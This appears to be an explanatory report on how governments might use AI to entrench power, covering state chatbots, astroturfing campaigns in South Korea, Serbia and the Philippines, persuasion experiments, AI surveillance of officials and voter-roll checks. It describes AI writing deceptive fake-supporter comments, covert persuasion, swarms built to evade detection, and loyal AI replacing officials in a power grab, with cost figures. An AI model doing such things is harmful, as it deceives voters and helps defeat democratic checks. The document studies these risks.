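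A government that runs its own chatbot doesn't have to persuade an outside publisher. On 29 September 2026 the US government launched a chatbot on America.gov to help people find federal information. At first it contradicted Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election. By 1 October it had stopped answering some political questions, including ones about past elections, though it still debunked other claims by Trump, according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). The change led to speculation that the administration had interfered. It may have, but officials who only wanted to keep a public service out of political arguments might have made the same change.

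Private government requests are much harder to detect than a public threat or a sudden silence. In 2026 the Oversight Board, which Meta created and funded to advise on content moderation, filed freedom of information requests in five countries about government pressure on AI companies. All five were refused, according to *Government Influence on AI Chatbots is a Black Box. That Must Change*, by board member Asare-Kyei (2026), so the extent of the pressure remains unclear. Researchers who track chatbots have recorded sudden shifts in political answers, but Metaxa and Engler acknowledge that such data cannot prove what caused them.

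### Are a few AI companies cheaper to influence than many newspapers?

In Besley and Prat's model of media capture, an incumbent must pay more to suppress bad news when there are more outlets, so a market with only a few popular chatbots would probably be cheaper to capture. The incumbent would have to deal with a few executives instead of hundreds of editors. If the companies depend on government contracts, the incumbent might not need to pay them anything.

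There are fewer AI companies than news outlets to influence, but this helps governments less than it might seem. Large AI companies have far more to lose than a regional newspaper, because customers around the world might leave if they learned that a company was taking political orders about its chatbot. Most governments also have little leverage over these companies. Orbán could move state advertising away from a Hungarian daily, but a Hungarian or Greek prime minister has no comparable contract to withdraw from a company in California. Such a government could block the service or fine the company, but voters would notice. The US president has much more leverage, since several leading developers are American and sell to federal agencies.

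Having a small market could occasionally help a government influence a chatbot's answers. A company that earns little in a country also loses little by changing the chatbot's answers in one language, as long as customers elsewhere don't find out.

Competition makes such a deal harder to keep secret, because anyone can put the same question to several chatbots and compare the answers. Personalised answers make the comparison less reliable, but a crude slant would be hard to hide. A voter who distrusts one chatbot can also switch to another or run an open-weight model that no company can alter remotely. However, officials can compare answers too, so a government could check at almost no cost whether a company was keeping its side of the deal, without the monitoring staff that Montesinos needed.

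Even complete control of chatbots would not replace control of the press. Chatbots mostly repeat what others have found out, so an incumbent who kept a story out of them would still have to deal with the newspaper that broke it and with its readers. An incumbent who already controls the newspapers may gain some influence over chatbots without further effort, because the models are trained on what those newspapers publish.

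## Fake supporters online, before and after language models

An incumbent can also try to change what voters believe about one another. In an inauthentic campaign, also called astroturfing, coordinated accounts pose as independent citizens and hide who runs them. The posts may be true, but the campaign deceives voters by making a few paid people look like a crowd.

Governments ran campaigns with fake online supporters long before language models could write a convincing comment. South Korean court records describe in detail how one of these campaigns worked.

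### South Korea's intelligence service in 2012

South Korean President Lee Myung-bak could not run again in 2012, so his party chose Park Geun-hye, who faced Moon Jae-in of the main opposition party. Before the vote, agents of the National Intelligence Service (NIS) posted messages supporting Park and attacking her rivals. *Political Astroturfing on Twitter* (Keller, Schoch and colleagues, 2020) reconstructs the campaign from court files and a 10% sample of Twitter posts. The files list 716 accounts that prosecutors had tied to the agents, so the researchers did not have to guess which accounts were fake.

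The agents met daily to receive their tasks, then went out to internet cafés to hide where they were posting from. They routinely created 20 or more accounts at once, and some ran several accounts from a single program. According to VICE News' *South Korean Spy Chief Jailed Over 2012 Election Smear Campaign*, they called Park "the only answer" to North Korean threats and mocked Moon as "an ex-convict" because he was arrested in the 1970s while protesting against the military dictatorship. The agents regularly told a chief officer how many tweets they had sent, followers they had gained, and posts by right-wing commentators they had shared, and gave the officer their passwords to check.

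A supervisor can count posts much faster than judge whether an account seems like a real person. Keller and colleagues argue that the agents therefore did just enough to meet the count. The known accounts posted about 100,000 original tweets in the sample. About 45,000 of these appeared on more than one account, and more than half the time the copies went out in the same second. The accounts were busiest during office hours and quiet at weekends, the opposite of ordinary users. By searching for copying and mutual sharing, the researchers found another 834 accounts that probably belonged to the campaign.

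The campaign was exposed when an opposition member of parliament found an agent in an outside office on 11 December, eight days before the vote, rather than through these patterns. The agent locked herself in for more than 40 hours and deleted over 180 files, but prosecutors still recovered account names, passwords and instructions.

The courts at first disagreed about whether this was election interference. In September 2014, a Seoul court convicted Won Sei-hoon, the agency's former director, of breaking the law governing the NIS but acquitted him of violating the election law, as Lee (2014) reported in *Ex-NIS chief gets partial conviction*. The Seoul High Court ruled in February 2015 that he had meddled in the election and sentenced him to three years in prison, according to DW's *South Korea jails former spy chief* (2015). That July, the Supreme Court ordered a new trial, according to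 Snopes' *South Korean Agency Confirms Efforts to Sway 2012 Election* (2017).

The retrial ended in August 2017 with a four-year sentence, according to the South China Morning Post's *South Korea’s former spy chief jailed for election meddling* (2017). The Supreme Court upheld it, and 11 of the 13 justices accepted that Won had broken the election law, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Lesson from the ruling*. The High Court had already found interference in 2015, while Park was in office, which weakens any suspicion that the retrial verdict reflected political influence under President Moon. The NIS had defended the posts as legitimate psychological warfare against pro-North Korean content.

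A military command also manipulated online opinion under Lee. In January 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of two of his former aides for using it to do so, according to Financial News' *Supreme Court upholds conviction of Blue House staff in Defense Security Command* (2026). Both main parties may have manipulated online opinion in 2012, according to reports by the broadcaster KBS cited in The Diplomat's *Social Media Manipulation of Public Opinion in Korean Elections* (2018), but only the governing side had a spy agency working for it. The NIS campaign used state staff, served one side and depended on concealment, so it meets all three conditions for entrenchment.

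Estimates of the campaign's size vary widely. The agents posted 110,000 messages before the vote, according to Yoo's *Former South Korean Spy Chief Sentenced to 3 Years in Prison*, which draws on Reuters and Yonhap. Prosecutors alleged 1.2 million tweets, according to Techdirt's *South Korean Spy Agency Allegedly Tried To Influence Presidential Vote* (2013). Keller and colleagues scaled up their sample, including the suspected accounts, and concluded there could have been more than 7 million tweets.

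Even 7 million tweets would have been only about 1% of original tweets in Korean over those months. The agents' accounts had about 1,800 followers each, compared with 431 for an ordinary user, probably because they followed one another. About 40% of the retweets they received came from other accounts in the campaign. Other people mentioned the agents less often than they mentioned ordinary users, and the topics the agents pushed did not catch on. Park won by 51.6% to 48%, and Keller and colleagues see no reason to think the campaign substantially affected the result. But their data cover only Twitter, where the political audience leaned liberal, and the agents also posted on other sites.

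### A network that promoted Serbia's ruling party

In April 2020, Twitter announced that it had removed about 8,500 accounts that promoted Serbia's ruling party and its leader, President Aleksandar Vučić. The Stanford Internet Observatory counted more than 43 million tweets from these accounts, or roughly 5,000 per account. They praised Vučić, attacked the opposition and spread links to friendly news sites.

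The Serbian network posted several times as much as the highest estimate for South Korea's NIS, but the evidence about who ran it is weaker. Prosecutors in South Korea had the agents' emails and testimony, while the public in Serbia had to rely mainly on Twitter's attribution, which no court tested. It is also unclear whether the state or the party paid for the work, so the campaign may not count as entrenchment.

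The volume of posts shows that a lack of text was not holding such campaigns back before language models. Neither campaign relied on fully automated accounts to produce the posts. In *It's not easy to spot disinformation on Twitter*, Stier, Keller and colleagues examined eight astroturfing campaigns and concluded that people were behind them. Software can repeat a message cheaply, but until recently it could not carry on an argument.

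### Operation "High Five" in the Philippines

In 2025, OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that it connected to Comm&Sense Inc, a marketing company in the Philippines, and named the operation "High Five". According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), the operators had ChatGPT analyse social media posts about political events, especially those involving President Ferdinand "Bongbong" Marcos, and suggest themes for replies. They then had it write large numbers of comments on each theme, usually no more than ten words long, in English and in Taglish, a mixture of English and Tagalog. They also used it to write sales pitches and statistical analyses of the campaign, probably for their client and for future ones.

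The comments praised Marcos or criticised Vice-President Sara Duterte, sometimes calling her "Princess Fiona". Starting in mid-February 2025, the operation ran five TikTok channels that posted the same videos with different captions. Dozens of other accounts commented on those videos, perhaps to make the channels look popular. These accounts had posted no videos, followed nobody and typically had ten followers or fewer. On Facebook, accounts that mostly had no friends commented on stories from mainstream news outlets, which had no apparent connection to the campaign.

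The operation posted at least thousands of comments. Most of those that OpenAI identified received no replies, likes or shares, and the rest received only single-digit numbers. The operators told ChatGPT that they wanted to flood the comment sections on Facebook. They generated several hundred comments on one ABS-CBN News story, but the story attracted about 23,000. The TikTok channels did somewhat better. Each had 6,000 to 12,000 followers, and views per video ranged from fewer than 100 to more than a million, though those figures may include fake engagement. OpenAI placed the operation in the second-lowest of six categories on a scale of how far influence campaigns spread.

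OpenAI refers only to a "presumed" client, so it has not established that Marcos or his government ordered the campaign. If a private supporter paid for it, the campaign was deceptive but did not use state power.

Using a hosted model also created a new risk of exposure, because the operators' requests, including the sales pitches that explained the whole plan, passed through OpenAI's servers. They apparently tried several times to return after the ban. An open-weight model on their own computers would have left no such record with a developer. It also could not have refused their requests, whereas ChatGPT has refused to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister.

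### What 100,000 comments cost

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides figures for a rough estimate of the human labour a language model saves on writing. In its experiment, people tried to change strangers' minds by text. Skilled debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, and ordinary participants earned £12 an hour. At that speed and pay, a writer would need about 2,640 hours to produce 100,000 comments of that length, at a cost of about £31,700.

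Suppose the model costs £2 per million tokens it reads and £10 per million it writes, where a token is about three-quarters of a word. For each comment, the model reads 500 tokens of instructions and context.

| 100,000 comments | Paid staff | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| 54 words each | £31,700 (2,640 hours) | About £170 |
| 10 words each, as in High Five | £5,900 (490 hours) | About £110 |

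The model is between 50 and 190 times cheaper than staff, and would still be much cheaper if its prices were ten times higher. But £31,700 is a trivial sum for a national government. The longer comments would take one and a half officer-years, and the NIS reduced its work further by posting the same text from many accounts. The saving matters more to a mayor, a small party or a marketing firm with several clients.

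The main benefit to a government is that a model can write every comment differently for little more than the cost of copying one. This would remove the repeated text that helped researchers find the NIS accounts.

The accounts still cost money. If each costs £1 to set up and maintain, and lasts for 50 comments before the platform removes it, this invented campaign would need 2,000 accounts, costing £2,000. With paid writers, the longer comments and the accounts would together cost about £33,700. With a model, the total falls by 94%, to about £2,170, and accounts make up 92% of what remains. Making accounts ten times more expensive would therefore raise the cost of the AI campaign about ninefold, while making the model's text ten times more expensive would less than double it.

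### AI agents that run the accounts themselves

The people behind High Five used ChatGPT to write copy quickly. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes a more ambitious design in which AI agents operate the accounts. It defines a malicious swarm as a group of agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a common goal while varying their tone and content, and adapt to people's reactions in real time. The agents also need little human oversight and can work on several platforms.

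Such an agent could join a local parents' group, discuss schools for several months and mention the election only once people knew it. Other agents could map who talks to whom and choose which communities to enter. They could continuously test versions of a message on small audiences and keep those that got the best response. One operator could direct thousands of these personas. The personas would not all stop posting after office hours or post identical sentences, as accounts run by employees sometimes do.

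Schroeder and colleagues separate what has happened from what they expect. Deepfakes and fabricated news outlets did appear in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. A pro-Kremlin network called Pravda has copied articles across hundreds of websites with few human readers, apparently so that AI developers will collect them as training data. The full swarm remains a projection, but some of its parts exist:

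| Feature | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Differently worded posts with one goal | Observed in High Five |
| Activity on several platforms | Observed in High Five, on TikTok and Facebook |
| Two-way conversations with voters | Reported in political campaigns and covert operations, according to Hackenburg and colleagues |
| Lasting identities | Absent from High Five, whose accounts had almost no followers or history |
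| Constant testing of messages | High Five analysed posts to choose its themes, but OpenAI describes no automatic testing |
| Gaining trust inside communities | Projected by Schroeder and colleagues |

It is uncertain how well platforms could detect a swarm. Keller and colleagues argue that no campaign can hide its coordination completely, because it has to send a coordinated message. Schroeder and colleagues expect varied wording and posting times to defeat detectors that look for suspicious similarity. Both can be right, because a thousand personas that support the same minister in the same week will have something in common, but so will a thousand real supporters who have just watched the same speech. Platforms therefore face the same trade-off between misses and false positives as a government searching for organisers, and would silence some real supporters if they used a strict detector.

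### How persuasive AI is in conversation

Hackenburg and colleagues tested AI against skilled human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations from 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or a model, without being told which, and rated it again. A typical conversation had six exchanges and lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change in a control group, who chatted with a model about something non-political.

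| Persuader | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers from an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | About 13 |

The 56 debaters, four of them world champions, had helped choose the topics, prepared for about eight hours on average and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. None of the 275 people tested in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

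The AI models were more persuasive mainly because they could deliver more information. They wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly. When the researchers limited the models to about the length and speed of the debaters' replies, the models did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted how far opinions moved, more so than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were poor at noticing false claims.

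In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with the control group, AI raised donations by 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised them by 7.

Language models also outperformed standard campaign advertisements in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), which tested seven models on 19,145 people. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok was the least.

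These results do not carry over directly to fake supporters. A ten-word comment has room for perhaps one fact, far fewer than a 294-word argument. Fake comments are meant to make an opinion look popular, which may work because, as Schroeder and colleagues argue, people often adjust their views to those of their peers. None of these experiments tested whether a false impression of agreement changes votes.

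### When the chatbot has to be subtle

The participants in those experiments were paid to have a political conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a general-purpose assistant and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. They randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to three groups.

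For eight weeks, one group's assistant secretly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It was to raise the subject only when the conversation gave a natural opening, such as a question about jobs. The second and third groups had an unmodified assistant, and the third also had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

The researchers then treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote in an imaginary referendum. The single open conversation moved the vote by 21 percentage points. Eight weeks of covert argument moved it by 1 point, with a plausible range from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect could be zero. On a broader scale of three questions, the covert effect was small but statistically significant.

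Covert persuasion was weak partly because the assistant raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the first group had seen it mention the subject. The researchers then added suggested topics and an economic news story to everyone's home page, but 40% of the first group had still not seen a mention by the end.

The rarity of openings for persuasion was only part of the problem. People whose ordinary questions offered more of them had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those whose questions offered few, but their opinions moved no further. A typical covert conversation contained 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Users in the covert group were also slightly more likely to find the assistant biased and less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

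Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans hold firm views on it, and they expect smaller effects in a prominent election. But they only changed the assistant's instructions. A company that trained its model to persuade, or had it argue more forcefully, might have more influence but would be easier to catch. The experiment suggests that an incumbent who pressured an AI company into subtly slanting its chatbot would gain little, though a shift of one point could still decide a close race.

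### Reach, trust and one-to-one conversation

The NIS could already produce text cheaply, and High Five could do it at almost no cost, but both struggled to attract attention. New accounts have no friends, no reputation and few real followers, so most of what they post goes unread. Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter had a similar problem. Schroeder and colleagues cite research that found 1% of users saw 70% of its content and detected no effect on opinions or turnout.

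An incumbent can get round this by using accounts that people already follow, such as those of ministers, celebrities or friendly news outlets. A captured television channel can report that "social media users" are furious with the opposition and show the fake comments to an audience that would not otherwise have seen them. Keller and colleagues suggest that online disinformation needs sympathetic media to have its full effect. Fake supporters are therefore more useful to a government that already influences the press.

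Harassment does not have this limit, because the target usually reads the replies. An operation that OpenAI thinks probably originated in China generated 220 comments for a video that falsely accused Mahrang Baloch, a Pakistani activist, of appearing in a pornographic film. The video showed 199 comments, so most of them were probably fake. Such comments can do damage even if few strangers believe them, because they can make a journalist or local candidate withdraw from public life. A language model can write abuse that responds to what the target has just posted, which used to take several people.

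Long private conversations are the other use that AI could change substantially, because they need so much labour. Suppose a country has 10 million voters and a conversation moves votes by 21 points, as in the experiment on basic income. To shift the national result by one point, a campaign would need conversations with about 476,000 people. At 14 minutes each, paid staff would need 111,000 hours, which would cost £1.3 million at £12 an hour. At the model prices assumed above, a model could hold the same conversations for about 5 pence each, or about £24,000 in total.

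The campaign would still have to find 476,000 people willing to talk. If it messaged every voter and 2% stayed for a full conversation, it would reach 200,000 people and move the result by about 0.4 points. The effect would probably be smaller in a choice between well-known candidates. The effect would also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A campaign would therefore have to hold most of its conversations shortly before the election.

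AI's price advantage also narrows when the cost of reaching people is included. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, estimated that winning over one voter with a chatbot would cost $48 to $74, compared with about $100 for ordinary campaigning. They also found that ordinary campaigning was much easier to expand.

A governing party that misused state records could have an advantage over an opposition party that had access to the same language model but not to the records. Tax offices, health services and schools hold phone numbers for most of the population, and people are more likely to answer a message that seems to come from one of these institutions.

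Repeated conversation might also make persuasion last longer. Velez and colleagues tested repeated hints and found no clear sign that their effect grew over time. Hackenburg and colleagues tested long conversations, but not a series of them with the same persona over several months. They note that messages between people who already know each other can be unusually effective, and an AI persona that remembers a voter's children and job might gain some of the trust that acquaintances have. But it would have to keep its story consistent for months, and the voter could ask to meet in person at any time.

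## Officials who can refuse, leak or delay

Using the state's powers against an opponent takes many more people than running a network of fake accounts, which a handful can do. For a politically motivated tax case, an inspector has to open the file, a prosecutor has to bring charges, and police officers may have to search a house. Striking an opponent's supporters off the electoral roll takes election staff at several levels. Any of these people can refuse, tell a journalist, or work slowly until the election has passed. Schneier on Security's *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans* (2025) notes that a new president's executive orders often have no real effect until public servants change what they do. Officials can also use this freedom to obstruct policies that voters chose, so it protects democracy only when they use it against an abuse.

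### Three attempts to use the state against rivals

President Richard Nixon wanted a head of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, who would pursue "our enemies and not go after our friends", according to Government Executive's *Nixon Sought IRS as Weapon* (1997). Nixon was angry that the IRS had investigated Republicans under President Kennedy, a Democrat, and audited Nixon's returns in 1963. On 11 September 1972, eight weeks before the presidential election, the White House lawyer John Dean gave the IRS commissioner, Johnnie Walters, a list of hundreds of people to audit, including staff and donors of Nixon's opponent, George McGovern.

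According to Time's *More Evidence*, Walters told Dean that acting on the list would be "disastrous" and took it to the Treasury secretary, George Shultz, who told him to do nothing. Dean kept pressing, but both men kept refusing. Walters locked the list in a safe and gave it to congressional investigators the following year. The agency's structure had made refusal easier. A 1952 reform had abolished all but one of its political appointments, and Dean complained that the White House had failed to place Nixon supporters there, according to Tax Notes.

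In a phone call in July 2019, President Trump asked Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden, a likely opponent in the 2020 election. The White House was holding back nearly $400 million in military aid to Ukraine at the time. An intelligence officer who had heard about the call from colleagues filed a formal complaint in August. The White House released the aid on 11 September, shortly after Congress learned of the complaint. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that exposure caused the release. Trump denied making the aid conditional on an investigation. The House of Representatives impeached him, and the Senate acquitted him.

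Officials' resistance did not always work under Nixon. Randolph Thrower, who ran the IRS before Walters, asked to see the president in 1971 to warn that White House staff were pressing the agency to audit anti-war leaders, journalists and Democratic members of Congress. Thrower never got the meeting and lost his job, according to Government Executive (2014). Nixon's aides also bypassed the commissioners. Time reports that they often got tax information from Vernon Acree, an assistant commissioner whom Nixon later promoted. Someone in the White House also gave a newspaper columnist a tax report on the brother of George Wallace, a rival for the presidency, according to an affidavit by a former Nixon aide. These accounts come from evidence given to congressional committees, not from court findings.

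The size of the task helps explain the different results. Auditing hundreds of people would have needed the agency's cooperation, which Walters could withhold, while copying one file needed only one willing official. If AI lets a few people do work that used to take a whole department, more abuses will be as easy to arrange as copying that file.

### AI that watches officials

Stanford University researcher Nagawa (2026) argues in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* that civil servants can resist abuses because politicians cannot fully observe what they think or do. An official who delays an improper order can blame the workload, and a leaker is hard to identify among the many people who read the document. But states are collecting more data on their own staff, and AI tools can merge and analyse records once kept in separate systems. Nagawa argues that illiberal leaders can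 now use these tools to find and punish large numbers of officials they consider disloyal. Her argument draws on both democracies and authoritarian regimes, and she wants the laws that protect civil servants updated to address this threat.

By merging records, an agency could expose officials who leak or delay. To find a leaker, it could combine the log of who opened a document with door records and phone data. It could detect delay by comparing how long each official takes to process files the leader cares about with how long they take on other files.

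The best-known American report of such monitoring remains unconfirmed. According to Reuters' *Musk's DOGE using AI to snoop on federal workers, sources say* (April 2025), Trump appointees told managers at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team led by Elon Musk, was using AI to search staff communications for language hostile to Trump or Musk. One manager reportedly warned staff, "Be careful what you say, what you type and what you do." Such a warning can silence people even if no monitoring software exists. Reuters could not establish whether the AI was in use. The EPA denied using AI to make personnel decisions with DOGE but did not directly address the monitoring.

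In October 2026 federal judge Denise Cote ruled that the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's personnel agency, had broken privacy law by sharing employee records with DOGE, according to FedScoop's *OPM illegally shared millions of employee records with DOGE, federal judge rules* (2026). Without a credible reason, OPM had given DOGE staff access to systems holding records on tens of millions of past, current and aspiring federal workers. The ruling concerns access to the records, not a search for disloyal employees.

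Governments can also screen job applicants for loyalty. In September 2026 a judge paused the use of a question asking applicants for federal jobs how they would advance the president's agenda, according to FedScoop's *Court blocks OPM ‘loyalty question’ from use in agency job applications* (2026). Two weeks earlier, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) had advised agencies that using AI to help evaluate applicants probably does not require the stricter risk checks, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). With both the question and AI evaluation, an agency could use a model to rank thousands of answers by enthusiasm for the president.

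Errors limit this kind of monitoring, as they limit surveillance of citizens. If 20 of an agency's 10,000 employees would leak or refuse an order, a system that flags 80% of them and 2% of everyone else would flag 16 of the 20 and about 200 others. Only about 7% of its flags would be correct. Staff who know about the system could also write more enthusiastic messages to avoid being flagged.

But an employer can act on weak evidence more easily than a court can, because it can deny a promotion or move someone to another office without proving anything. A leak inquiry also starts with a much smaller group. If 40 people opened the document and one of them leaked it, about half of the same system's flags would be right. Monitoring is therefore a greater threat to an official who has already leaked something than to one who privately disagrees.

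### AI that replaces officials

A leader who could replace officials with AI would not have to monitor them. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar observe that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and other workers, who can refuse to help. If AI systems could do those jobs, a leader could have a workforce loyal to one person. The researchers don't expect this by default, because there would be pressure to build systems that follow the law. But heads of state have the authority to push for systems that obey them, and an emergency would weaken scrutiny. It is also hard to specify what a system should do when, for example, a president and a court disagree about what is legal.

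Davidson and colleagues expect loyal AI systems to help elected leaders weaken checks on their power even without a military coup. Governments have legal powers they rarely use because they lack staff, and cheap AI labour would let them use those powers against selected opponents. Loyal AI systems would also replace employees who might refuse an order or report it. The researchers worry most about this in bodies meant to check the executive, such as electoral commissions. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) also warn that automating officials' discretionary decisions could push states towards despotism, though they see a risk that AI will leave states too weak as well.

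A complete workforce of this kind needs AI much more capable than today's. Davidson and colleagues assume systems that surpass top human experts and, in some scenarios, robots that replace soldiers. To run a tax agency alone, AI would have to work reliably for months, interview taxpayers and settle disputes with other agencies. Selecting people for investigation is much easier, because current models can read a tax return, compare it with other records and draft a notice.

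In a hypothetical example, an opposition party has 2,000 large donors, and a careful reading of their tax returns would find a real mistake in 600. At three hours per return, tax officers would need 6,000 hours, or more than three officer-years, and would probably notice that every name was a donor's. A model could read the returns in a day. Each of the 600 audits would be based on a real mistake, and the abuse would be ignoring the same mistakes in everyone else's returns. An auditor who received one of these files could not see that, whereas Walters could refuse because Dean handed him the whole list.

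### Who is needed to challenge a voter's registration

US states already use software to select voters for citizenship checks. Texas checked its voter roll with Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE), a database-matching system that belongs to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). DHS expanded it in 2025 so that states could check whole rolls at once. States have since run at least 67 million registrations through it, according to PBS News' *Supreme Court lets Trump administration use revamped federal voter eligibility database* (2026).

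The government has a neutral reason for the checks, since noncitizens may not vote in federal elections. In seven states with about 35 million registered voters, the first searches flagged roughly 4,200 people, or about 0.01%, according to ProPublica and The Texas Tribune. Some were ineligible, including people whom election staff had registered by mistake even though they had marked on their forms that they were not citizens. Others were citizens whom the federal data still listed as noncitizens.

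In Missouri, state officials told county clerks to temporarily block flagged voters from voting before anyone had confirmed that the flags were correct. Clerks recognised neighbours and colleagues on the lists. In Boone County, the second form that clerk Brianna Lennon checked had the initials of one of her own staff, who had registered the voter at his citizenship ceremony. About 70 clerks from both parties complained to the speaker of the state's House, and the election board in St. Louis followed its lawyer's advice and did not change its flagged voters' eligibility. In January 2026 the state sent out shorter lists and told clerks to restore the other voters. St. Louis County's list fell from 691 names to 133.

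The complaints may not have caused that correction, because DHS had meanwhile gained access to passport data. But the St. Louis board's decision kept its flagged voters eligible until then. In Texas, Travis County officials investigated their 97 flagged voters and found that at least 10%, and probably up to 21%, were citizens, according to PBS News. The Texas Tribune reported that in April the Texas secretary of state, whose office had sent out the lists, raised concerns with the federal government about SAVE's accuracy.

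Not every official resisted. The elections administrator in Denton County, Texas, followed the state's instructions and removed voters who missed the deadline for proving their citizenship, though he feared that some were eligible. DHS told Congress that SAVE gave the right answer in 98% of manual checks in 2025, according to The Washington Times (2026). That figure would not have helped him decide, because it does not show how many of the flagged people are citizens, and in Boone County more than half were.

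If software took over the selection and the paperwork, fewer people would have to cooperate:

| Step | People needed now | People still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Combine federal records | Agency heads, lawyers, technicians | An official who grants access, a few technicians |
| Submit the voter roll | State election chief and staff | State election chief |
| Choose whom to challenge | State staff, county clerks who check the forms | Whoever writes the instructions |
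| Write to voters and assess replies | County clerks | Staff for disputed cases |
| Cancel the registration | Clerk or election board | Someone with legal authority, who might approve a whole list |
| Hear a challenge | Election board or judge | Election board or judge |
| Apply the roll on polling day | Poll workers | Poll workers |

Most of the people who drop out could have recognised an error or an abuse. Poll workers remain, but they see only that a name is missing. If a model were instructed to look harder for problems in districts that favour the opposition, very few people would know.

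Monitoring would also put pressure on the clerks who stayed. One Texas clerk said she gave flagged voters "many chances" before removing them. If the state tracked how quickly each clerk closed cases, she would look slow for doing this.

The same technology could protect voters if officials wanted it to. Several Texas counties found proof of citizenship for flagged voters by asking the state's driving-licence agency. The secretary of state's office had not made this check or told the counties to make it. A model could run it for every flagged voter and also read their registration forms.

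### How much the remaining people can do

Someone with legal authority still has to sign, and one refusal can be enough, as Walters showed. But a leader who needs one signature instead of the cooperation of fifty clerks can look for someone willing to sign. The signer also needs time to check what the software has done. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) quotes an IT manager at the US Department of Agriculture who said that staff cuts had made constant human involvement impractical. He wanted AI agents to have minimal privileges and continuous monitoring instead, but an official from the border agency disagreed. They were discussing IT in general, but staff shortages would also weaken the review of voter lists.

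Lawmakers can remove local officials' discretion without AI. A new Ohio law requires local boards to cancel a voter's registration "promptly" once the secretary of state's checks mark the voter as a noncitizen, according to PBS News' *Critics fear a midterm purge*. North Carolina will require a hearing before a county can cancel a challenged registration, so a wrongly flagged voter would have more protection there even if both states used the same software.

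Courts have been a strong check on the current US administration's election plans. The Justice Department has sued 30 states and the District of Columbia for their full voter rolls, including confidential information. By mid-October 2026, judges had issued final rulings in 26 of these cases and thrown out the vast majority, according to ProPublica's *How Judges Eviscerated Trump’s DOJ Voter Data Lawsuits* (2026). Eight of the 26 judges were Trump appointees. The states could refuse because they held the data and could defend themselves in court.

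But court protection can be slow or temporary. A judge blocked the expanded version of SAVE in June 2026, but the Supreme Court suspended that ruling in September while the appeal continues. The Supreme Court's decision had little effect on the November midterms, mainly because federal law already forbids systematic removals from voter rolls within 90 days of an election, as Votebeat's *Why the Supreme Court’s latest pro-Trump ruling* (2026) explains. In the OPM case, Cote issued a preliminary order after four months, but the final ruling took 20 months, and many DOGE employees had left the government by then.

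Arrests and searches still need police officers, who can refuse, but many steps that entrench incumbents need no force. A clerk can cancel a registration, and a tax office can open an audit, without the police.

Automated decisions can also leave better evidence than a private conversation between officials. A log that recorded an instruction to select opposition donors would be hard to explain away, but investigators would have to obtain it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, spent 18 months examining DOGE's data practices. Four agencies gave it incomplete information and two did not engage with it, according to FedScoop's *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices* (2026). Reuters also reported that DOGE staff used Signal, an app that can delete messages automatically.

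Government employees can still tell outsiders what to investigate. In August 2026 the Department of Homeland Security began its own search for noncitizens on state voter rolls. PBS News reported that a federal whistleblower described the search as rushed, full of errors and possibly in violation of state laws, while the department defended it as diligent and professional. If software had done more of that work, fewer employees would have been able to report it.

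## Hungary's 2026 election: AI content, captured media and a defeat

During the campaign for Hungary's parliamentary election of 12 April 2026, allies of Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party controlled much of the press, fake accounts promoted Fidesz politicians, and AI-generated videos attacked its main opponent, Péter Magyar's TISZA party. The new government has since alleged that Orbán's secret services also spied on the opposition. Fidesz still lost, with 36.3% of the domestic party-list vote and 52 of the 199 seats, while TISZA won 55.8% and 141 seats, according to Political Capital. The electoral system, which had given Fidesz two-thirds of the seats in 2022, gave TISZA 71%.

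### What the videos showed and who published them

Demény, Krekó and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Influence*, a Political Capital study, traced the most prominent videos to their publishers:

| Date | Scene | Publisher | Plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 October 2025 | A cartoon about TISZA's alleged domestic plans | NEM | 28 million |
| 17 October 2025 | Magyar muttering in a straitjacket | NEM | 7.4 million |
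| 28 October 2025 | Magyar announcing pension cuts | Balázs Orbán, Fidesz's campaign chief | 500,000 |
| 31 October 2025 | Magyar and a colleague dragging a young man from his home into the army | NEM | 10 million |
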